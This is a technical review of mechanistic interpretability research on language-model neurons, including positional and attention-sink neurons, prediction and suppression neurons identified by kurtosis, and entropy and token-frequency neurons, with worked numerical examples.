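Ruscio and colleagues trace much of this information to the causal mask. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head divides its attention among however many tokens the mask leaves visible. For example, if the current token has a weight of 1 before this division, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on, the weights add up to 1 at the first position, 4.1 at the fifth, 9.3 at the twenty-fifth and almost 10 from the fiftieth onwards. The current token's share therefore falls from 100% to 24%, then to 11%, and settles at 10%. This share differs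 clearly between early positions but hardly at all between later ones.

When the team removed the causal mask without retraining, the influence of absolute position fell to between 9% and 35% of its original strength. A model that suddenly attends in both directions may behave abnormally in other ways, but the result fits the findings of Haviv and colleagues.

Rotary models also appear to carry less absolute position information than models with position vectors. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained probes on models that attend in both directions. With position vectors, the probes explained 82% to 99% of the variation in position in the first five layers. With rotary encoding, they never explained more than 32%. Because these models have no causal mask, the result probably understates how much position information Llama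 or Pythia can represent.

In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied small six-layer models that had to work out the distance between two marked words. In a model with position vectors, removing these vectors from the stream reduced accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same size. When the researchers added rotary encoding to such a model, this difference disappeared after the second layer. They conclude that rotary encoding suppresses explicit position information in the stream. The task depends on distances, which rotary encoding supplies directly, so absolute positions may matter more in ordinary text.

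Haviv and colleagues found something similar with ALiBi, another scheme based on distances. The model without any position encoding seemed to contain more information about absolute position than the ALiBi model did. Perhaps computing absolute positions is less useful to a model that already has access to distances.

The clearest position-related neurons in later models concern the first token. In many models, this token receives a very large share of attention from all later positions, making it what researchers call an attention sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) identified a small set of "sink neurons" that contribute to this effect. Attention sinks coincide with unusually long vectors in the residual stream, and setting the sink neurons to zero made the first token's vector shorter. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found that this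 vector's length grows from about 1 at the embedding to 594 in layer 5, around 14 times the typical length at later positions.

Sink neurons aren't strictly positional, however, because they also act on long runs of a repeated word such as "the". The way attention works suggests why. At the first position, attention can return only information about that token. In a run of identical tokens, it averages identical vectors, so the result is the same however rotary encoding changes the weights. A neuron in the next MLP layer then receives the same input at the hundredth "the" as at the first. On ordinary text, the neuron would look like a detector of the first position.

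Researchers have also tested whether attention sinks depend on the BOS token or on the first position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS token eight places to the right in Llama and Mistral, a strong sink appeared at its new position. But Qwen, which doesn't add a BOS token, still forms a sink at the first position. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink to a circuit spanning two blocks and concludes that the structure of causal attention is enough to produce it, whatever the first token means. Either cue seems able to produce a sink, and their importance may differ between models. These experiments measure attention, so they don't settle whether individual BOS neurons respond to the token or to its position.

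The evidence suggests that any positional neurons in rotary models would mostly respond to the first token or switch near the start of the text, and that oscillating neurons would be rare or absent. The original test could easily miss neurons that respond so early in the text, because it excludes those that fire only on the first 17 tokens of a 2,048-token context. With a context of 8,192 tokens, it would exclude those that fire only on roughly the first 70.

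A better test would divide mutual information by its maximum and analyse the first position separately. It would also place the same passage at different distances from the start of the text, to separate the effect of position from that of the words. Some neurons may depend on both. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* points out that a rotary head could favour one token at even positions and another at odd positions, and a preliminary look at Pythia did not rule this out. A neuron that reads from such a head might fire equally often at every position, so its mutual information with position would be zero, even though position affects which words activate it.

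## Which late-layer neurons promote or suppress sets of tokens?

Many neurons in a model's later layers raise or lower the logits of a set of related tokens. Researchers recognise token detectors and positional neurons by what activates them, but many of these later neurons are easier to recognise by their output weights. One neuron in GPT-2 medium, which Gurnee and colleagues call a prediction neuron, raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, most of which stand for years. Another, which they call a suppression neuron, lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Early token detectors in OPT suppress a token that the model has just read, whereas suppression neurons lower the logits of tokens that might come next.

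### The weight test

The test for these neurons starts with the dot product of a neuron's output weights and each token's unembedding vector. To count the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues use cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. Without this division, a token with an unusually long unembedding vector would seem more strongly affected than the rest.

They also subtract the average unembedding vector from every token's vector, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Lowering the logits of 50 tokens for years by 1 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising all the other logits by 1. After the subtraction, both changes give the same numbers.

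Three statistics then summarise the numbers. If z is a token's cosine, μ the average over the vocabulary and s the standard deviation, they are

variance = average of (z − μ)²

skew = average of (z − μ)³ / s³

kurtosis = average of (z − μ)⁴ / s⁴

The third power keeps the sign, so skew is positive when the most extreme values are high and negative when they are low. The fourth power heavily weights rare, very large values. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

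Suppose a neuron has a cosine of exactly 0.3 with 50 year tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Its cosines with all other tokens are random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The year tokens make up only 0.1% of the vocabulary, and they raise the variance from 0.0004 to about 0.000489. But they raise the average fourth power from 0.00000048 to about 0.00000851. The kurtosis is therefore

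0.00000851 / 0.000489² ≈ 36

and the skew is about +2.4. The 50 tokens account for 18% of the variance and 94% of the fourth power, which is why kurtosis is so good at picking out a small set. If the cosines with the year tokens were −0.3 instead, the kurtosis would be the same and the skew would be −2.4.

The following table compares this neuron with other invented ones, all with the same background noise.

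| Neuron's cosines | Variance relative to noise | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise only | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 tokens at +0.3 | 1.2 | +2.4 | 36 |
| 50 tokens at −0.3 | 1.2 | −2.4 | 36 |
| 25 tokens at +0.3 and 25 at −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 36 |
| half the vocabulary at +0.1, half at −0.1 | 26 | 0 | 1.2 |

Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. The last row resembles what Gurnee and colleagues call a partition neuron, which divides the vocabulary into two large groups and promotes one while suppressing the other. Their example from GPT-2 medium promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't, so it helps determine whether the next token starts a new word. Partition neurons stand out by their variance, and a search for high kurtosis alone would miss them.

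Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of a neuron's effects but don't measure their strength. If a neuron's output weights were a hundred times smaller, both values would stay the same, but the neuron would barely change any prediction.

The statistics also don't show what the affected tokens have in common, so the team applied the several hundred labels from their activation tests to neurons' effects on output tokens. For example, they checked whether a neuron's effects differ between tokens that contain a digit and tokens that don't. They did this for neurons with close counterparts in models trained from other seeds, and found neurons that affect sets such as second-person pronouns and single-digit numbers. They also found clusters of neurons that all affect the same set. Almost all of the matched neurons in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

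### Promotion first, suppression last

Gurnee and colleagues then computed the statistics for every neuron in five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds. Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. This pattern varied little across the five models. The comparison uses the number of neurons of each kind in each layer, so individual neurons don't need counterparts in other models.

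GPT-2's weight tying might have produced the pattern, so the team repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which don't tie weights and have between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same, so weight tying can't be the cause, and the order isn't peculiar to one model size. Only the GPT-2 models show that the order holds across seeds, because the Pythia comparison used one model of each size.

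Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models: four sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, and three of Microsoft's Phi models. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the network in all of them, were most common about 85% of the way through, and then declined. Suppression neurons were most common in the final layers, where they outnumbered prediction neurons.

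The proportions differed widely between model families. Phi models had nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer, five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia. If the first range applies to both kinds, GPT-2 has roughly 2–3% prediction neurons and 3–5% suppression neurons per layer. Lad and colleagues point out that Phi models perform better than others of their size, but they don't establish a connection between performance and neuron density. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the other two Phi models. The percentages are hard to compare with other work because the paper follows the earlier procedure without stating a kurtosis cut-off.

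The order by depth is part of a broader hypothesis that models process a token in four stages:

1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers build up information about meaning and context but make little progress towards a prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many components, including prediction neurons, turn this information into candidates for the next token.
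4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove what is no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities, with suppression neurons doing much of the work.

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and expect several stages to overlap in practice.

To connect prediction neurons with the third stage, they applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. They then compared the resulting provisional predictions with the model's final one. The two started to converge much faster at about the depth where prediction neurons became common.

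This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measurements use the unembedding. Middle layers might represent candidate tokens in different directions from those the unembedding reads, with later layers gradually switching to the unembedding's directions. The logit lens would then fail in the middle layers even if the model had already computed its prediction, and the weight test would miss neurons that promote tokens there. Both measurements would improve together as the directions changed, whether or not the prediction neurons caused the improvement.

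This objection mainly affects the rise of prediction neurons after the midpoint. The evidence for the change from promotion to suppression is stronger, because that change occurs in the last few layers, where the unembedding is nearly the right way to decode the residual stream.

### Why do year-suppressing neurons fire before years?

Gurnee and colleagues sorted activations by the token that actually came next and found that neurons that suppress years fired far more often when that token was a year. Their explanation is that such a neuron fires when a year is plausible but uncertain.

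Suppose that a text has 1,000 positions and that a year is plausible at 100 of them, for instance after "in" or "since". A year follows at 40 of these and at none of the others. A neuron that responds only to plausibility might fire at 80% of the plausible positions and 1% of the rest. It fires at 32 of the 40 positions where a year follows, or 80%. Where no year follows, it fires at 48 of the 60 plausible positions and 9 of the other 900, or 6% overall. The neuron is about 13 times as likely to fire before a year as before anything else, even though at plausible positions it fires at the same rate whether or not a year follows.

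Where a year cannot come next, its logit is already low, so lowering it further would barely change the prediction. A suppression neuron can improve predictions only where the model would otherwise give too much probability to the tokens the neuron suppresses.

Suppose that, without the neuron, the model gives years a total probability of 60% at the 100 plausible positions. Years follow only 40% of the time, so the model is overconfident. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) for the question of whether a year comes next is

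−(0.4 × log 0.6 + 0.6 × log 0.4) ≈ 0.75

If the neuron lowers the logits of all year tokens by 0.81, their total probability falls to 40% and the average error falls to 0.67. But at the 40 positions where a year does follow, the error rises from 0.51 to 0.92. Anyone who examined only those positions would conclude that the neuron is harmful, because the error falls only at the other 60.

This example shows what Gurnee and colleagues mean by calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and the actual frequency of events. Their observation doesn't yet show that the neuron improves calibration, because the firing pattern would look the same if the model were already well calibrated and the neuron made it underconfident. Testing this would require silencing the year-suppressing neurons and comparing the predicted probability of years with how often they occur. The team did not run this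 experiment on prediction or suppression neurons, and their evidence comes from weights and recorded activations.

There is some indirect evidence that the last layers correct overconfidence. Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the provisional prediction, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. In some Pythia models, entropy rose in the last layers, so these layers made the model less certain.

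But suppression doesn't always have this effect. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, halving the odds of the first flattens the distribution to 54%, 31% and 15%, while halving the odds of the second sharpens it to 78%, 11% and 11%. The term "residual sharpening" therefore describes only one possible effect of suppression neurons, and Lad and colleagues allow for both sharpening and flattening.

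### Do the neurons work as an ensemble?

GPT-2 medium has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they form an ensemble of neurons that each give a noisy estimate of whether the next token is a year, for example. If the neurons' errors are partly independent, they tend to cancel, so the combined estimate is better than any single one.

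How much an ensemble helps depends on how independent the errors are. If n neurons have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Ten neurons with independent errors reduce the variance to 10% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten neurons reduce it only to 55%, and adding more cannot bring it below 50%. Gurnee and colleagues don't report how correlated the errors are, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

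Several neurons might also share a target for other reasons. They might divide up the contexts, with one responding to years in citations, another to dates of birth and a third to the second half of a range such as "1939–1945". Each would then act alone in its own contexts, so little averaging would take place. The activation function could explain why a model has both neurons that promote years and neurons that suppress them. GELU activations are never strongly negative, so a single neuron can push the logits of years strongly in only one direction. Strong adjustments in both directions therefore require at least two neurons, even without any noise to average out.

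The most direct test is an experiment on words ending in "-ing". Lad and colleagues collected 24-token passages, half of them followed by "ing". They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons for this ending and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to tell from the neurons' activations whether "ing" would come next. Each probe used either one neuron or a group.

Every group probe was more accurate than every single-neuron probe. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, so here too, neurons that lower a token's probability were good indicators that it was about to appear. On its own, such a neuron predicted "ing" about as well as the full model, and groups of prediction neurons did better.

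The results show that the neurons carry different information, as the ensemble account requires. But neurons that each handle separate contexts would also do better as a group, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. The comparison with the full model also gives the probes an advantage, because they learned to answer one yes-or-no question on a balanced set of examples, while the model has to choose among all tokens at every position. A probe can also combine activations in ways that the model never does.

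Lad and colleagues also deleted whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones. Except at the ends of the network, this usually left 72–95% of the model's prediction accuracy intact without retraining. They see this as a sign of ensembling, since removing one member of an ensemble rarely changes the combined result. But layers before the midpoint were also robust, and they contain few prediction neurons. Their robustness must have a more general source, perhaps the residual stream, which carries earlier results past any missing layer. Each deletion also removes thousands of neurons together with the layer's attention heads. The team ran these experiments only on GPT-2 and Pythia, so they have no causal results for Phi, where prediction neurons are most common.

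Another of their results fits less well with the idea that many layers vote on the same question. In Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, MLP layers in the second half of the network wrote in directions nearly perpendicular to those of their neighbours, whereas layers that repeated each other's votes should write in similar directions. This suggests that each layer contributes something different, although a few shared votes could be hard to see in the combined output of thousands of neurons.

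Gurnee and colleagues also connect suppression neurons with self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023 as the Hydra effect. When researchers disable one component of a model, later components make up for part of the loss. Suppression could cause this. Suppose earlier components raise the logit of "years" by 5 and suppression neurons remove 40% of any increase, leaving 3. If someone disables a component that contributed 3 of the original 5, the suppression neurons remove 0.8 of the remaining 2, leaving 1.2. The logit falls by 1.8 instead of 3.

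This mechanism supports the idea that suppression neurons correct earlier estimates. It doesn't require an ensemble, because a single neuron could provide the same correction. It also complicates any test of the ensemble account, because if silencing one prediction neuron changes little, the rest of its ensemble may still be promoting the same tokens, or later suppression neurons may be suppressing them less. An experiment on the last layer would avoid most of this ambiguity, since no later layer can compensate. Researchers could silence one, two, four and then all of the last-layer neurons for a set of tokens, and check whether the error on those tokens grows as the formula predicts.

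### Where do these neurons go when a model repeats its layers?

The GPT-2 and Pythia results come from models that run each layer once, so the last layers by number are also the last to run. In looped models, layer number and running order can differ because the residual stream passes through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. Many looped models also have initial layers (the prelude) and final layers (the coda) that run only once.

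In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models. In most, these neurons tended to be in the coda. The exception was Ouro, which has no coda because all 24 of its layers belong to the repeated block. Its prediction and suppression neurons were inside the loop.

This location is unusual. Other researchers converted a version of Llama into a looped model with four layers in the prelude, six in the loop and four in the coda, and trained it with 32 repetitions of the loop. It runs 4 + 6 × 32 + 4 = 200 layers for each token, and the coda makes up the last 2% of them. In ordinary models, prediction neurons start to become common halfway through. Their location in looped models apparently depends on closeness to the output rather than on the share of the computation that is complete.

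One likely reason is that a neuron inside the loop acts on every pass. If it promotes tokens in the first pass, the next pass starts with a stream that already contains a provisional prediction. Ouro's behaviour fits this explanation. When Blayney and colleagues decoded its stream with the logit lens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell in the early layers of later passes and recovered towards the end of each pass. The early layers seem to convert the provisional prediction back into a form the rest of the block can use. A model with a coda can avoid this conversion by leaving the prediction to layers that never feed back into the loop.

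The converted models are weaker evidence than models that looped from the start of training. They began as ordinary pretrained models, so their coda may have inherited its neurons from the original's final layers. Blayney and colleagues treat the neuron counts as secondary to their attention measurements because a repeated layer has the same weights on every pass. A count based on weights can't show whether a neuron in Ouro acts on all four passes or only on the last.

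### What the weight test misses

The weight test measures only the direct path from a neuron to the logits. A neuron halfway through a 24-layer model writes to a stream that twelve more blocks will read. It might have no recognisable direct effect on year tokens but still raise their probability by activating the prediction neurons for years in layer 20. The test would identify only the layer 20 neurons as prediction neurons. Later layers can also cancel what an apparent prediction neuron has written. Lopardo and colleagues found that early vectors are hard to translate into predictions, which is a reason to distrust the test most in the first half of a model.

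The counts also depend on the kurtosis cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues use 10 in some comparisons, but no natural gap separates prediction neurons from the rest. With the noise from the earlier example, a neuron needs at least eight tokens at a cosine of 0.3 to reach 10, or about 45 tokens at 0.2. A neuron that affects a single token at 0.3 has a kurtosis of only about 4, although that token is 15 standard deviations from the average. A neuron that raises a tenth of the vocabulary by the same amount also fails, with a kurtosis of about 7.5. The test therefore favours sets of a few dozen to a few thousand tokens. A fixed cut-off is also easier to pass in wider models, because cosines between unrelated vectors are smaller and the same set stands out more.

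Using raw products instead of cosines would change the results again. If the single token's unembedding vector were twice as long, its cosine would stay the same, but its product would double to 0.6 and the neuron's kurtosis would rise from about 4 to 18. Some real tokens are so rare in the training data that the model never learned sensible vectors for them, and the extreme lengths of those vectors can distort such calculations.

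#### The sign problem in gated models

In gated models, the test can't separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Gerstner and Schütze note that a gated neuron behaves the same if the signs of its second set of input weights and its output weights are both reversed. This reversal also changes the sign of the skew, so the same neuron would move from one family to the other.

A model's initial weights are normally as likely to be positive as negative, and training doesn't favour a gated neuron over its mirror image. Each neuron's skew is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative, so we should expect about equal numbers of apparent prediction and suppression neurons in every layer of a gated model, whatever the neurons do. A gated model such as Llama could have the late shift from promotion to suppression without it showing up in a count based on weights.

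Researchers could solve this by recording whether each neuron's activation is usually positive or negative on real text, then reversing the sign of the skew for the usually negative ones. Some neurons would still fit neither label, because they promote their tokens in some contexts and suppress them in others. Reversing the sign doesn't change kurtosis, so claims about where the two families occur together, such as the one about looped models, don't depend on the sign.

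#### Neurons with several sets of tokens

A neuron that affects several unrelated sets at once may fail the test even if each set is clear. Suppose the neuron that has a cosine of 0.3 with 50 year tokens instead split its output weights equally among ten such sets in perpendicular directions. Its cosine with the tokens in each set would fall by a factor of √10, to about 0.095, and its kurtosis would fall from 36 to about 5. It would look nearly like noise, although it systematically affects 500 tokens.

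Skew can mislead in a similar way. A neuron that promotes 30 tokens and suppresses 20 others equally strongly has a kurtosis of about 36 and a skew of about +0.5. The test labels it a prediction neuron, even though it suppresses two-fifths of the tokens it strongly affects.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed a way to separate such neurons into components. They first tested whether high kurtosis indicates a single concept. Other researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each strongly promote one concept, and had shown that disabling them made the models worse at producing knowledge about that concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. This supports the link, although these neurons were known partly for their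 clear effects on the vocabulary, which would favour high kurtosis from the start.

Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that have a higher kurtosis than the vector itself. If w is the neuron's weight vector and v is the new direction, it searches for the v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a direction that strongly affects a small set of tokens. The second penalises moving away from the original neuron, because the search could otherwise end at any set of tokens in the vocabulary. The number λ balances the two terms. After finding one direction, the method hides the tokens that stand out most and searches again, for a total of 50 rounds. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels.

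They tried this on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. To test the channels in the output weights, they inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat what it is given, and counted how many generated tokens belonged to a particular channel. Removing that channel from the vector reduced the count by 87–90%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron increased it by 14–24% on average, though this varied widely between cases.

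The channels therefore seem to be separate parts of the neuron's output. The experiment doesn't show how much each part matters in ordinary use, because the model was decoding an isolated vector rather than predicting text with the neuron in place. Some reduction was inevitable because the team counted the tokens that the removed direction promotes most.

Different texts can activate a neuron through different input channels, but whenever it fires, it writes to all of its output channels at once, in fixed proportions. A neuron with one output channel for years and another for punctuation can't promote years alone, so other neurons have to cancel the unwanted part. Some apparent suppression neurons might exist for this purpose. Researchers could test this by checking whether a suppression neuron tends to fire together with mixed neurons (those with several output channels) that promote the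 tokens it suppresses, in contexts where those tokens are implausible.

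## Which neurons change confidence or switch attention heads off?

Some neurons in a model's last layer change how confident the prediction is. They have large output weights but barely change any token's logit relative to the others. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the next-token distribution. Suppression neurons can also make a model less confident, but by lowering the logits of particular tokens. Attention deactivation neurons, which occur in earlier layers, reduce what an attention head adds to the residual stream.

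### How can a neuron change confidence but not the ranking?

Before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies a final LayerNorm, which centres the residual stream's entries on zero and divides them by their standard deviation. A larger standard deviation therefore makes the logits smaller. A neuron can shrink all the logits together by writing a large vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

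Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. Doubling the divisor halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19%. The entropy rises to 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens, but the tokens stay in the same order.

The neuron has to write a very large vector to do this. Once LayerNorm has subtracted the average, the standard deviation is proportional to the stream's length. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the stream increases the total length by only 0.5%. Doubling the length requires a perpendicular vector 1.73 times as long as the stream. An entropy neuron therefore needs large output weights, large activations or both.

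The ranking of the tokens can still change slightly because GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector after the division, and this vector's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest.

### The discovery in GPT-2 medium

Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights in one of their GPT-2 medium models. Most responded to the BOS token, but one exception was neuron 23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer when counting from 0), which had the 15th-largest weights. Its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model, which was puzzling because a last-layer neuron can only affect the prediction.

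The team fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the LayerNorm divisor and the entropy but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. The prediction error rose or fell depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident.

Neuron 22.2882, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction (the cosine similarity between the two neurons' output weights is −0.886). Raising its activation reduced the divisor and the average entropy, which makes it an anti-entropy neuron. GPT-2 small has an even more pronounced pair. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may use one or more directions of the residual stream to adjust its overall confidence.

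They caution that fixing an activation shows what a neuron can do, but not whether the model uses it that way on ordinary text. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

Those cases may have a geometric explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it. Suppose the stream has a component of −5 along the neuron's direction and a length of 10 in all other directions combined, so its total length is about 11.2. If the neuron adds 5, the component disappears, the length falls to 10 and the model becomes more confident. If the neuron adds 15, the component becomes +10, the length rises to about 14.1 and the model becomes less confident.

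### Writing where the logits barely change

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* how a large vector can leave more than 50,000 logits almost unchanged. They used singular value decomposition to divide the residual stream into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly a step in that direction changes the logits. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, and the singular values drop to nearly zero at around the 755th.

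The last dozen or so directions form what the team calls an effective null space. The six entropy neurons they selected in GPT-2 small write almost exclusively into it. By comparison, a random vector projected onto 12 of 768 directions would typically keep only about an eighth of its length.

The team then separated the neurons' two routes to the prediction. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in prediction error at each token, which gave the total effect. They repeated this while holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value, which left only the direct effect on the logits. The share that depends on LayerNorm is then

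1 − direct effect / total effect

If a neuron's total effect is 0.010 and its direct effect is 0.002, then 80% of the effect is indirect. The total and direct effects were about the same for 100 random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total.

The share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia (410M and 1B) and Gemma 2B. The mechanism can work in Llama because RMSNorm, a version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the average, still divides by a measure of the stream's size. Pythia and Gemma have the same kind of neuron, but much of its effect doesn't depend on the divisor. The share is only a rough guide, because the two routes can partly cancel each other. If one raises the error by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.2, the total effect is an increase of 0.1, which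 is smaller than either.

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain some of the variation. Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream during training. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. This fits the stronger effect in GPT-2, since Gurnee and colleagues list a dropout rate of 0.1 for their GPT-2 models and zero for Pythia. But Stolfo and colleagues examined the null space rather than the neurons in this comparison, and only in one pair of small models.

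### What happens without LayerNorm?

A more drastic test is to remove the changing divisor from the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's original GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the divisor in one LayerNorm after another with a fixed number while continuing to train the model. GPT-2 medium needed only 500 training steps, and its prediction error was 2.76, compared with 2.74 for a control model given the same extra training but with LayerNorm kept.

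The team then replaced the activations of the model's three strongest entropy neurons with their averages, one neuron at a time. This increased the prediction error each time in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The lack of effect was almost inevitable, because a neuron that writes only into the null space can't affect the logits once the divisor is fixed. But it also means the neurons hadn't acquired another way to influence the prediction during the extra training. Replacing the activations also had a much weaker effect in the control model, so the extra training accounts for part of the change.

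The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86 in the original, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034 from what was probably 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020). We would expect this if entropy neurons normally restrain the model's confidence. But Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for entropy neurons to be the only cause, since removing LayerNorm also changes the input to every attention and MLP layer.

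### When do entropy neurons help?

As with the neurons that suppress years, lowering confidence raises the prediction error when the leading candidate is correct and reduces it when the candidate is wrong. The possible reduction is largest when the model is nearly certain. Suppose a candidate has a probability of 99% and we treat all other tokens as a single alternative. Halving the logits lowers that probability to about 91%, which raises the error only from 0.01 to 0.10 if the candidate is correct, but reduces it from 4.6 to 2.4 if it is wrong.

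Stolfo and colleagues tested neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small by resetting its activation to its average whenever it exceeded that average. The results indicate that the neuron normally makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B had a similar effect.

Repeated text is one of the things that activate neuron 11.2378. When the team repeated passages of 100 tokens, GPT-2 small became much more confident during the second copy, and four of its six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. When the team limited the neuron to its average activation from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to 70%. In ordinary web text with shorter repetitions, the reduction was at most 20%.

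Induction heads are attention heads that let a model continue repeated text. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Forcing one such head to attend only to the first token lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text left the activation at about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, not to the particular token that should come next.

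### Token frequency neurons

The same paper describes a second kind of last-layer neuron that affects confidence, the token frequency neuron, which raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data. Suppose "the" is 1,000 times as common as "lemur", and a neuron adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to its logit. The logit of "the" then rises by 0.69 relative to that of "lemur", which doubles the odds of "the" over "lemur".

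Such a neuron is useful because token frequencies are a sensible fallback when the context gives little information about the next token. In Pythia 410M, the team found that the model's predictions tended to be closer to overall token frequencies when it was less confident.

To find these neurons, the team replaced a neuron's activation with its average and then restored the part of the logits that varies with log frequency. If restoring that part undid much of the change in prediction error, the neuron must have acted largely through token frequency. The team also found such neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, though in GPT-2 small the entropy neurons had a much larger influence on how close predictions were to the token frequencies.

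One of these neurons, 23.417 in Pythia 410M, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the actual token frequencies, so Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model would otherwise predict common tokens too often. The neuron generally makes the model less confident, but on repeated text it made the model more confident. That may be because lowering the logits of common tokens flattens a prediction when the top token is common but sharpens it when the top token is rare.

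### Entropy neurons in newer models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in five models, the newest being Llama-3-8B (2024). They selected last-layer neurons that had little effect on the logits and wrote largely into the null space. These made up at most 0.2% of the layer. In Llama-3-8B, they had smaller output weights than other neurons, rather than larger ones as in GPT-2, so a search for large weights would have missed them.

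Small output weights don't necessarily mean a small effect. In a gated MLP, doubling a neuron's second set of input weights and halving its output weights leaves its behaviour unchanged. But the team chose the neurons by their weights and didn't report how much the neurons change entropy, so it isn't clear that they work the way GPT-2's do.

The team instead tested whether the neurons discourage copying from the context. A typical prompt contained the claim that Paris is the capital of Italy, followed by the same sentence for the model to complete. "Italy" would be copied from the context, while "France" would come from memory. The team replaced the activations of all the selected neurons with their averages and counted how many answers switched to the context. They did the same for 100 groups of random neurons.

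| Model | From neither source to context | Random neurons | From memory to context | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The evidence that entropy neurons suppress copying is weaker than Tighidet and colleagues' conclusion suggests. In four of the five models, the increase in copying after the intervention came mostly from answers that had matched neither the model's memory nor the context. Mistral was the only model in which many more answers than expected switched from memory to the context. The intervention changed at most 1% of all answers in any model.

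A uniform change in confidence also can't explain the changed answers. The team always took the most probable token, and dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which token that is, so the neurons must have some effect on the ranking. In GPT-2, the constant vector that LayerNorm adds might contribute to this effect, but Llama's RMSNorm has no such vector.

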